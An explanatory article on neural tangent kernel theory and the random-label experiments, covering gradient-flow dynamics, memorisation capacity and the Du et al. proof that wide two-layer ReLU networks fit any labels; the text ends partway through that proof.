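# Fitting corrupted labels with wide neural networks: what the neural tangent kernel theorems prove

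## How training a wide network comes to be described by a kernel

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match known answers on a set of examples. Large networks can match the answers even when these are replaced with random values, leaving no pattern to learn. From 2018 on, researchers proved that training almost certainly achieves this if the network is wide enough, meaning its layers contain enough neurons, and no two training inputs are identical (some versions also rule out parallel inputs). Most of the proofs rest on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function of two inputs that measures how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output on the other.

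### The network and its training

A training example consists of an input x and a label y. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the label is the number that the network should return for that input. There are n examples, with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ. Labels are corrupted when someone replaces some or all of them with wrong or random values.

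Much of the theory concerns a network with two layers. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, write it as

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x), with r running from 1 to m.

The network's width is m, the number of hidden neurons. Neuron r takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector wᵣ, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) σ, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The output layer multiplies each neuron's result by a sign aᵣ, adds up the products, and divides the sum by √m. Initially, every coordinate of wᵣ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and aᵣ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In their main theorem, Du and colleagues hold the signs fixed and train only the weight vectors, which contain md numbers in all.

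The squared loss, L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², measures the misfit on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, which obeys a differential equation and is easier to analyse. When the loss reaches zero, the network interpolates the labels.

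Training error is the error on the n training examples, and test error is the error on examples not used in training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) call the difference the generalisation error in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

### Existence, optimisation, generalisation

People often confuse three questions about fitting labels: whether weights exist that reproduce the labels, whether gradient descent finds such weights, and whether the trained network predicts well on new inputs.

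Whether some setting of the weights fits the labels is the easiest question to settle. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labels on n inputs of dimension d. Much smaller networks are enough under extra conditions. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, assume that the inputs are at least some minimum distance apart and that the labels come from a finite list. If d is fixed, and the distance shrinks and the list grows no faster than some power of n, a narrow, deep network with on the order of √(n log n) parameters suffices. This matches an earlier bound and, for large n, is far fewer than one parameter per example.

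The first layer of this network projects the inputs onto a line. The next layers assign each input two long integers, whose binary digits encode the positions and labels of a block of examples. The remaining layers decode the digits until a position matches the input's. In effect, the weights are a hand-written lookup table, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to find it from a random start.

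Du and colleagues begin from the point that the existence of fitting weights does not explain why gradient descent reaches them. The loss is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so a path that always leads downhill could in principle end at a loss above zero. The theorems from 2018 on answer the optimisation question of whether it does.

When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the training error went to zero while the test error stayed at chance. A theorem that covers every possible labelling, including random ones, therefore cannot on its own guarantee a low test error.

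### An equation for the predictions

An overparameterised network has more adjustable parameters than training examples. Typically many different settings of its weights give zero loss, so the weights have no single point to converge to. Du and Rangarajan (2022) point out in their lecture notes, *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, that the predictions do have such a point, because the prediction for each training example has to reach its label. It is therefore more useful to follow the predictions than the weights.

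Write θ for the list of all trained weights and uᵢ(t) for the prediction on xᵢ at time t. Let gᵢ(t) be the gradient of that prediction with respect to θ, that is, the list of rates at which uᵢ changes as each weight changes. Gradient flow moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. For the squared loss this gives

dθ/dt = Σⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ) gⱼ.

By the chain rule, the prediction on xᵢ changes at the rate

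duᵢ/dt = gᵢ · dθ/dt = Σⱼ (gᵢ · gⱼ)(yⱼ − uⱼ).

Now collect the inner products gᵢ · gⱼ in an n-by-n table K(t), the predictions in a vector u and the labels in a vector y. The n equations become one:

**du/dt = K(t)(y − u).**

The table K(t) is the Gram matrix, and the neural tangent kernel is the function that gives the inner product of the gradients for any two inputs. The derivation is exact at any width, given a convention for the slope of the ReLU at zero. The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much an error on example j changes the prediction on example i. If two inputs have similar gradients, their predictions tend to move together.

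The labels appear in the equation only in the error y − u. They also influence K(t) indirectly, because they affect how the weights change and the gradients in K(t) depend on the weights. If K stayed constant as the weights moved, the labels would affect training only through the error.

### What happens when K is fixed

Suppose for now that K does not change. Because K is symmetric, the space of prediction vectors has n mutually perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which K multiplies by a number, called an eigenvalue. K is also a Gram matrix, so none of its eigenvalues is negative. If an eigenvalue is zero, some weighted combination of the n gradients cancels out, and no small change to the weights can alter the corresponding combination of predictions.

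Split the starting error y − u(0) into its parts along the eigenvectors. The part that belongs to eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others. In the closed form that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, use, with time rescaled to absorb the learning rate,

u(t) = (I − e^(−Kt)) y + e^(−Kt) u(0).

If every eigenvalue is positive, e^(−Kt) goes to zero and u(t) goes to y. This holds for any y, so the predictions converge to the labels whether those are correct, partly wrong or random, although the time it takes depends on how the labels line up with the eigenvectors. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, determines the guaranteed speed, since the length of the error vector at time t is at most e^(−λ_min t) times its initial length. Optimisation theorists call this a linear rate because the logarithm of the bound falls along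 a straight line over time.

An example with two training points shows how the kernel affects fitting. Suppose K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and both predictions start at zero. The eigenvalues of K are 1.5 for equal changes in the two predictions and 0.5 for opposite changes. Training fits labels (1, 1) to 99% by about t = 3.1 and labels (1, −1) by about t = 9.2. If the two inputs coincide, all four entries of K become 1 and the eigenvalues become 2 and 0. With labels (1, −1), the two examples' effects on each prediction then cancel, so the predictions stay at zero. No function could fit these labels, because it would have to return two values for one input.

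A fixed kernel also determines the outputs on new inputs. If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, its final output on a new input x is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. Statisticians have long used this formula, which is called kernel regression. It gives a prediction for any labels, including random ones, and whether that prediction is good is again a question of generalisation.

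### Why the output carries a factor 1/√m

All this depends on K staying constant during training. In an actual network K is not exactly constant, but the factor 1/√m in front of the sum keeps the change small when the network is wide.

At the start of training, the network adds up m terms with random signs, each of ordinary size. These terms mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √m in size, and dividing it by √m keeps the output at ordinary size at any width. The gradient with respect to a single weight vector is also divided by √m, so its size is about 1/√m. Each entry of K is a sum of m products of two such gradients, each about 1/m in size, so the entries stay about the same size as m grows and fitting does not slow down.

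The distance that each neuron travels does fall. For inputs of length 1, the weight vector wᵣ moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) times the length of the error vector. If the smallest eigenvalue of K(t) stays above some λ > 0, the error shrinks exponentially, and adding up the movement over all time gives a total of at most

√(n/m) · ‖y − u(0)‖ / λ.

Du and colleagues derive a bound of this form, and it goes to zero as m grows. The output can still change by a normal amount because the changes in the neurons' terms add up, whereas the random starting terms cancel each other. Gradient descent moves neurons with positive and negative signs in opposite directions, so both push the output the same way. For example, if m = 10,000 and we ignore the factors that depend on n and λ, each neuron moves by about 0.01. The factor 1/√m turns this into a contribution of about 0.0001, and 10,000 such contributions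 add up to about 1.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect in ReLU networks with three hidden layers of varying width, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as one over the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and as one over the width in the middle layers. The kernel's change also fell roughly as one over the width, faster than the bound they had proved.

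Training is called lazy when the weights move so little that the kernel stays almost constant. The name can be misleading. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found in experiments that as width grows, the change in each hidden neuron's activation vanishes, but the combined size of the changes does not. Under a different scaling, the mean-field limit, the kernel changes throughout training even in very wide networks, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes.

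### The infinite-width theorem of 2018

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved that it becomes constant in the limit of infinite width. The networks are fully connected and may have any fixed number of layers. All parameters are initially drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of neurons feeding into it. This scaling generalises the factor 1/√m.

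Their Theorem 1 describes the kernel before training. At finite width, the kernel depends on the random starting weights. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, starting with the first, it converges in probability to a fixed function. This function depends only on the number of layers, the activation function (the nonlinear function in each neuron, such as the ReLU) and the variance of the starting weights. The theorem requires a Lipschitz activation function, meaning one whose slope is bounded.

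Theorem 2 covers training and also requires the activation function to be twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative. It assumes that the total training signal up to a finite time T, meaning the integral of its size over time, stays bounded in probability as the widths grow. For the squared loss this always holds, because the error only shrinks. Under these conditions, as the widths go to infinity in the same layer-by-layer order, the kernel at time t converges to the fixed limit of Theorem 1, uniformly for all t between 0 and T. In the limit, therefore, du/dt = K(y − u) holds with a constant K.

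Jacot and colleagues also proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite on inputs of length 1, provided that the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation function is not a polynomial. If the inputs are distinct and have length 1, every eigenvalue of K is positive, so the limiting dynamics fit any labels.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how wide a real network must be for the limit to describe it well. It also fixes the training time T before letting the widths grow. For any tolerance above zero, one can choose T long enough for the limiting dynamics to bring the loss below it, and then widths large enough for the network's loss to fall below it too. But a smaller tolerance may require a wider network, and reaching zero loss takes unlimited time, which the theorem does not cover. The smoothness condition in Theorem 2 also excludes the ReLU, although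 Jacot and colleagues thought the condition was there only to simplify the proof and used ReLU networks in their own experiments. One experiment compared four-layer networks of widths 500 and 10,000. After 200 training steps, the narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider one's had hardly changed.

Lee and colleagues removed the time limit a year later. They proved that the kernel's largest change over all of training is of order one over the square root of the width, provided that the loss is squared error, the learning rate is small enough and the limiting kernel has positive eigenvalues. This result also concerns what happens as the width goes to infinity.

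### What a proof for finite width needs

A proof that a network of a specific finite width fits its labels must show that K is invertible at the start of training, with its smallest eigenvalue well above zero, and that it stays that way until training ends.

The starting condition holds largely because each entry of K(0), for the two-layer network, is an average over m independent random neurons and so is close to its expected value when m is large. The expected values form the infinite-width Gram matrix H∞, which Du and colleagues proved invertible whenever no two inputs are parallel. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ0, is still the standard measure of how fast such networks fit, for instance in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026). The number of parameters matters because K(0) is invertible only if the n gradients are linearly independent,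 which requires at least n parameters.

Keeping K invertible is harder, because the argument risks being circular. The weights move little because the error shrinks fast, the error shrinks fast because K stays invertible, and K stays invertible because the weights move little. For some architectures this circularity is still unresolved. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026), on the type of network behind current language models, proves convergence at a linear rate if the kernels of the attention layers stay well-conditioned. It states that this condition is hard to ensure before training, though one could check it numerically during training.

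The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) resolves the circularity for smooth models by induction over the training steps. Let θ_min > 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of K(0), and suppose that the gradients change slowly enough within a certain distance of the starting weights. Then gradient descent with a small enough step size h stays within that distance, and after k steps the loss is at most (1 − hθ_min)^(2k) times its starting value. The distance grows as 1/θ_min, and the permitted rate of change of the gradients shrinks as θ_min², so a small eigenvalue makes the condition much harder to meet. ReLU networks do not meet this condition at any width, because the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when a neuron switches on. The proof for these networks must instead show that only a small share of the neurons switch on or off during training.

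## The 2016 random-label experiment

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones and trained standard image classifiers on them without changing the training procedure. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly. The theorems are attempts to explain this result.

Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. After cropping, each image had 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values each, so the input dimension d was 2,352. Two of the four networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, convolutional networks that slide the same small filters over every part of the image. The other two were fully connected, with one or three hidden layers of 512 neurons. All four had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per training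 image. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

Zhang and colleagues corrupted the labels by replacing each one, with probability p, with a class drawn uniformly at random. At p = 1 the labels carry no information about the images. Each image kept its new label throughout training. They also corrupted the images in three ways. First, they applied the same random reordering of pixels to every image, which preserves the information but destroys the local structure that convolutional filters use. Second, they applied a different random reordering to each image. Third, they replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

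The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 without regularisers. Random guessing scores 10%.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
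| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The result nearly held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With no retuning, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for chance.

The networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every level of label corruption, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. So they still learned something from the correct labels while fitting the wrong ones.

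Random labels slowed training by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. In kernel theory, the slowdown comes from how the labels align with the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. Networks also fitted the noise images, and began fitting them sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to fit with arbitrary labels because they lie further apart than real images of the same class. This agrees with the two-point example above, where opposite labels were slow to fit because the inputs were similar.

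### What regularisers changed

A regulariser is a change to training that is meant to improve predictions on new data, usually by discouraging complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested three regularisers. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random neurons at each step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as crops.

With true labels, the regularisers improved test accuracy, but the networks still generalised without them. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.84% with all three regularisers, 72.95% with data augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none.

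The regularisers did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels either. With default weight decay, Inception and the deeper fully connected network still fitted 100% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, although AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, a network with dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18% of them.

### Why capacity bounds say nothing here

Before 2016, the standard explanation of good test performance relied on capacity, meaning how flexibly a class of functions can fit data. If the class is too inflexible to fit noise, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern.

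Rademacher complexity makes this precise. Take functions h that output +1 or −1, and draw random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class H on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

R(H) is the average agreement between the random signs and the function in H that matches them best. If H contains a single function, R(H) is 0, because the agreements and disagreements cancel on average. If H contains just the two constant functions, the better one matches the majority sign, and R(H) is about 0.8/√n, or 0.004 for 50,000 examples.

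Suppose H can fit every pattern of signs. Then for each draw of σ, some h in H satisfies h(xᵢ) = σᵢ for all i, so the sum is (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ² = 1, the highest value possible for any class.

The complexity enters a standard bound, which Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, quote from a textbook. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

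test error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the class of two constant functions, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to about 0.022, so training and test error can hardly differ. For a class that can fit every assignment of signs, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound holds trivially because an error rate never exceeds 1.

Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels in ten classes, whereas Rademacher complexity is defined over every assignment of plus and minus signs to the data points. They therefore wrote that they expected a complexity of about 1 for such networks, a reasonable extrapolation from the experiment. The same reasoning applies to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points on which a class of functions can produce every two-way labelling.

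*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the experiment rules out the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express. If the reachable functions formed a low-capacity class, training and test error would have to be close. Random labels force the test error to be high, but the training error was near zero.

Another classical approach, uniform stability, bounds how much the trained function can change when one training example is replaced. This bound does not depend on how the labels relate to the inputs, so it is the same for true and random labels and cannot explain the difference in test error.

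None of this contradicts the classical theorems. Low capacity guarantees a small gap between training and test error for every possible data distribution, but a network without that guarantee may still do well on a particular one, such as labelled photographs. The experiment is also consistent with guarantees that depend on the solution found, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far the learned distribution over functions departs from one fixed before training. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and uninformative ones when the data were noisy. The random-label experiment therefore rules out explanations based on capacity alone, but not those that refer to the data and the solution found.

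Kernel regression presents the same puzzle. Zhang and colleagues used it to fit the true MNIST labels exactly and got a test error of 1.2%, which regularisation did not improve. A kernel with an invertible Gram matrix can fit any labels, so limited capacity cannot explain the low test error here either.

### Weights that fit any labels

For CIFAR-10, the two-layer network with 2n + d weights that Zhang and colleagues constructed to fit any labels on distinct inputs has 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the smallest network in the experiment had. The network is

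f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a · x − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

All n neurons share one direction a, which accounts for d weights. The thresholds bⱼ and the output weights wⱼ account for n each.

The proof first picks a direction a along which the inputs have n different projections zᵢ = a · xᵢ, and numbers them in increasing order. It places one threshold just below each projection, so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on. Neuron j is off for every input before the j-th and on from the j-th onwards. The first label determines w₁, the second determines w₂, and each later neuron corrects the output at its own input without changing the outputs at earlier inputs. The equations for w therefore form a triangular system with positive numbers on the diagonal, which always has a solution.

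With projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, −1 and 1, solving for the output weights in order gives 2, −8 and 16. The function passes through all three labels, but between them it rises to 2 and falls to −4.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, later showed that about √n hidden neurons in a three-layer network suffice for most datasets, although the number of parameters still grows in proportion to n. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, then reduced the number of parameters to √n, up to logarithmic factors, with a network 12 neurons wide and about √n layers deep. The lookup-table network of Yang and Yang matches this earlier bound. Both need some condition such as a minimum distance between inputs, since without one the number of parameters must grow in proportion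 to n.

Vardi and colleagues also showed that √n parameters is close to the minimum, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most of order W². A network this small needs very precise weights. If each of W weights has B bits, a fixed architecture has at most 2^(WB) settings. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign two labels to n inputs, so WB must be at least n. A network that fits a million arbitrary labels with 1,000 weights therefore needs at least 1,000 bits per weight, whereas networks in practice use 16 or 32.

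All these constructions use the whole dataset to choose the weights directly, whereas gradient descent has to reach them from a random start. Vardi and colleagues left open whether standard training can fit n examples with far fewer than n parameters.

### Patterns before noise

A network that can fit pure noise might also fit true labels by memorizing each image separately. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared how networks learn real data and noise. One experiment trained a fully connected network for a single pass through the data, from 100 different random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. On noise images, error rates differed between examples by no more than chance would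 produce. Some real examples are easy to learn, presumably because they share patterns with many others.

Arpit and colleagues then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. During that second phase, the share of held-out images whose predicted class flips under a tiny change to the pixels also rose sharply. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and fit noise afterwards. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that stopping early brought no benefit on CIFAR-10 with true labels, where there was little noise to learn.

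The two groups differ more on regularisers. Arpit and colleagues trained a convolutional network at many regularisation strengths and found that dropout in particular could hinder it from fitting random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Zhang and colleagues had mostly used default strengths. Both results can hold, because a network with typical regularisation can still fit noise, while stronger regularisation can slow or limit that fitting.

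### Measuring capacity in bits

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit a set of random labels, but did not measure how much more they could have fitted. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit for transformer language models. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits and has no pattern that could be used to shorten it.

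A trained model assigns each sequence a probability P, and a code based on the model needs −log₂ P bits to write the sequence down. The saving, 704 + log₂ P, is the number of bits the model has memorised about that sequence. Morris and colleagues added up the savings over the dataset and repeated the training with larger and larger datasets. The total rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

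The models had roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters and were trained for a million steps each. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to size, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 random sequences. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds on what the architecture can hold, since gradient descent may miss better solutions.

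The constant depends on the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that predict one random label per input. They also found that training time depends mainly on f, the fraction of the capacity the data would fill. Reaching 99% training accuracy took about 12 · e^(11.1f) passes for f between 0.02 and 0.51, which is about 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and 3,100 at half. A heavily overparameterised network therefore fits the same random labels far faster than a network with little spare capacity.

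More recently, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) disputed that capacity grows in proportion to size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they attribute the earlier results to short training and limited tuning. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with as many as 40,000 passes and an extensive search for good settings. The smallest width that stored every fact grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for each entity and relation and so grows with the dataset. By the counting argument above, the remaining weights could not hold that much information at fixed precision as the number of facts grows, so the table must hold most of it. The result is therefore compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter when the table is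 counted.

### Random labels as a probe

All these experiments train the whole network on noise, so they don't measure how much image-specific information a network keeps when it trains on true labels. To measure this, Becker and colleagues gave each training image a second, random label. They added an output layer, the random-label prediction head, and trained it to predict the random label from the features the network computes for its normal task. The error on the random labels adjusts only this head, so the rest of the network trains exactly as it would without the head.

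They attached such a head to a vision transformer and trained it on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels. After training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% by chance. As a check, they froze the network at different stages of training and trained a new head on each. The head failed on the untrained network, so the information must come from features the network had learned. Heads attached after the first layer scored near zero, while those on later layers scored much higher.

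Becker and colleagues interpret the head's accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity. The estimate is rough, because Rademacher complexity is defined by the best function in the whole class for each set of random labels, while the head uses features learned from the true labels. The accuracy also depends on the size of the head. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a head with 10,000 outputs could predict all the random labels, while one with 1,024 could do so only on small subsets of the data. Across networks of different widths, though, the accuracy correlated strongly with how well the same networks fitted random labels when trained on them directly.

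The head can also regularise training by penalising features from which it can predict the random labels. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the head's accuracy to chance and left training accuracy unchanged, but test accuracy fell. Becker and colleagues suspect that memorising individual images helps when a dataset has few examples of each kind. Consistent with this, the penalty improved test accuracy on ImageNet only when they trained on a large fraction of the images.

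## Two-layer networks: the proof that gradient descent fits any labels

In 2018, Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network to zero, whatever the labels are. Their network is much simpler than the ones Zhang and colleagues had trained on random labels, but the proof gives an explicit width, step size and speed of convergence. All three depend on the inputs through a single number, λ0.

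### The theorem

The network is again f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x). It has no biases, which are trainable constants that neurons in most networks add to their weighted sums. Du and colleagues make these assumptions:

- Every input has length 1, and the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of the infinite-width Gram matrix H∞ is positive.
- Every label lies between −C and C, for some constant C.
- The weight vectors wᵣ have standard Gaussian starting values, and the output signs aᵣ are random and stay fixed.
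- Gradient descent minimises the squared loss and uses all n examples at every step.
- The width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), where δ is the probability of failure one is willing to accept.
- The step size η is at most a constant times λ0/n².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, the predictions u(k) after k steps satisfy

‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)ᵏ · ‖u(0) − y‖² for every k.

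The loss therefore falls at a linear rate. At the largest permitted step size, reducing it to a fraction ε of its starting value takes on the order of (n²/λ0²) · log(1/ε) steps. The required width does not depend on ε, so a network of fixed width can fit the labels to any accuracy if trained long enough. For gradient flow, the same width guarantees that the squared error at time t is at most e^(−λ0 t) · ‖u(0) − y‖².

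The only condition on the labels is that they are bounded. The theorem assumes unit-length inputs for convenience. It still holds if the lengths lie between two positive bounds, but the required width then also depends on the ratio of the bounds.

### The matrix H∞

Neuron r is on for an input x if wᵣ · x ≥ 0. In that case, the gradient of the output with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m, and otherwise it is zero. Multiplying the gradients for two inputs and adding up over the neurons gives the Gram matrix, which Du and colleagues call H(t):

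Hᵢⱼ(t) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × (the share of neurons that are on for both xᵢ and xⱼ at time t).

The signs drop out because aᵣ² = 1. The weights affect H(t) only by determining which neurons are on for which inputs, and the proof depends on this.

At the start, every weight vector points in a uniformly random direction. Take two inputs at an angle θ and look at the plane that contains them. A neuron is on for an input if its direction, projected onto this plane, lies within 90 degrees of that input. The two half-circles of suitable directions overlap in an arc of π − θ out of a full circle of 2π, so the expected share of neurons that are on for both inputs is (π − θ)/(2π). For inputs of length 1, θ is the arccosine of x · x′. This gives the closed form that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*,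 use:

**H∞(x, x′) = x · x′ (π − arccos(x · x′)) / (2π).**

An input paired with itself gives 1/2. Perpendicular inputs give 0 because their inner product is 0. Opposite inputs, x and −x, also give 0 because a randomly initialized neuron is on for both with probability zero.

With two training inputs, H∞ has 1/2 on the diagonal and a single number h off it, so its eigenvalues are 1/2 + h and 1/2 − h. If h is positive, the smaller eigenvalue corresponds to opposite labels such as (1, −1). When the inputs are 60 degrees apart, x · x′ is 1/2 and the fraction of neurons active on both inputs is 1/3, so h = 1/6 and the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. At 1 degree, h is about 0.4971 and the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.0029. Starting from predictions of zero, an infinitely wide network fits the labels (1, −1) to 99% by about t = 14 at 60 degrees and t = 1,600 at 1 degree, which is more than 100 times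 as long. Equal labels are fitted faster at the smaller angle, by about t = 4.6 at 1 degree compared with t = 7 at 60 degrees.

For small angles, the smaller eigenvalue is close to θ/(2π), with θ in radians. Adding inputs to a dataset cannot raise λ0, because the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most that of any block formed by keeping some of its rows and the matching columns. A single pair of inputs 1 degree apart therefore keeps λ0 below 0.003, however well spread the other inputs are.

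### The proof

As described earlier, small weight movements and fast error decay each depend on the other, so the proof has to avoid circular reasoning. Du and colleagues do this first for gradient flow.

The proof begins with the Gram matrix before training. Each entry of H(0) is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, and its expected value is the matching entry of H∞. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such averages stray from their expected values, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every entry is within a constant multiple of √(log(n/δ)/m) of its expected value. Changing each entry of a symmetric n-by-n matrix by at most ε changes each eigenvalue by at most nε. A width of order (n²/λ0²) · log(n/δ) is therefore enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) above ¾λ0 with that probability.

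Next, they let the weights move. Suppose that no weight vector has moved further than a distance R from its start. Neuron r can have switched on or off for input xᵢ only if wᵣ(0) · xᵢ was already within R of zero. Because xᵢ has length 1, wᵣ(0) · xᵢ is a standard Gaussian number, and the probability that it falls in this range is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. An entry of H involves two inputs, so its expected change is at most about 1.6R, and the expected changes of all n² entries add up to at most 1.6n²R. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, turns this into a bound of 1.6n²R/δ that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting

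R = cδλ0/n²

with a small constant c (0.15 will do) keeps the total change below λ0/4. The smallest eigenvalue then stays above λ0/2. This holds for every arrangement of the weights within distance R of the start, including whichever one training produces.

While the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0/2, the error must decay. From du/dt = H(t)(y − u),

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u) ≤ −λ0 ‖y − u‖²,

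so the squared error is at most e^(−λ0 t) times its starting value. The error itself, without the square, decays at half that rate, as e^(−λ0 t/2).

This decay limits how far the weights can travel. With λ0/2 as the lower limit on the eigenvalues, the earlier bound on the distance that each weight vector travels becomes

R′ = 2√n · ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m · λ0).

Du and colleagues' version of this bound lacks the factor 2 because they use λ0 instead of λ0/2 as the decay rate of the unsquared error. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which gives the width only up to a constant. They use the correct rate in their appendix, where they train both layers.

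The exponential decay keeps the total distance the weights move finite. NYU Tandon's 2022 lecture notes, *Optimizing wide networks*, give a simpler argument for smooth activation functions that assumes only that the predictions stay bounded. Under that assumption, the weights could keep moving at a constant speed, and the required width grows as the square of the training time.

If R′ is smaller than R, every weight vector stays within R of its starting point forever, and the error keeps decaying exponentially. To prove this, suppose some weight vector reached distance R, and consider the first time this happened. Until then, all the weight vectors were within R of their starting points, so the smallest eigenvalue was at least λ0/2 and the error was decaying exponentially. No weight vector could therefore have moved further than R′, which contradicts the assumption that one reached R.

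It remains to find the width that makes R′ smaller than R. Rearranging the inequality gives

m > (4/c²) · n⁵ · ‖y − u(0)‖² / (λ0⁴δ²).

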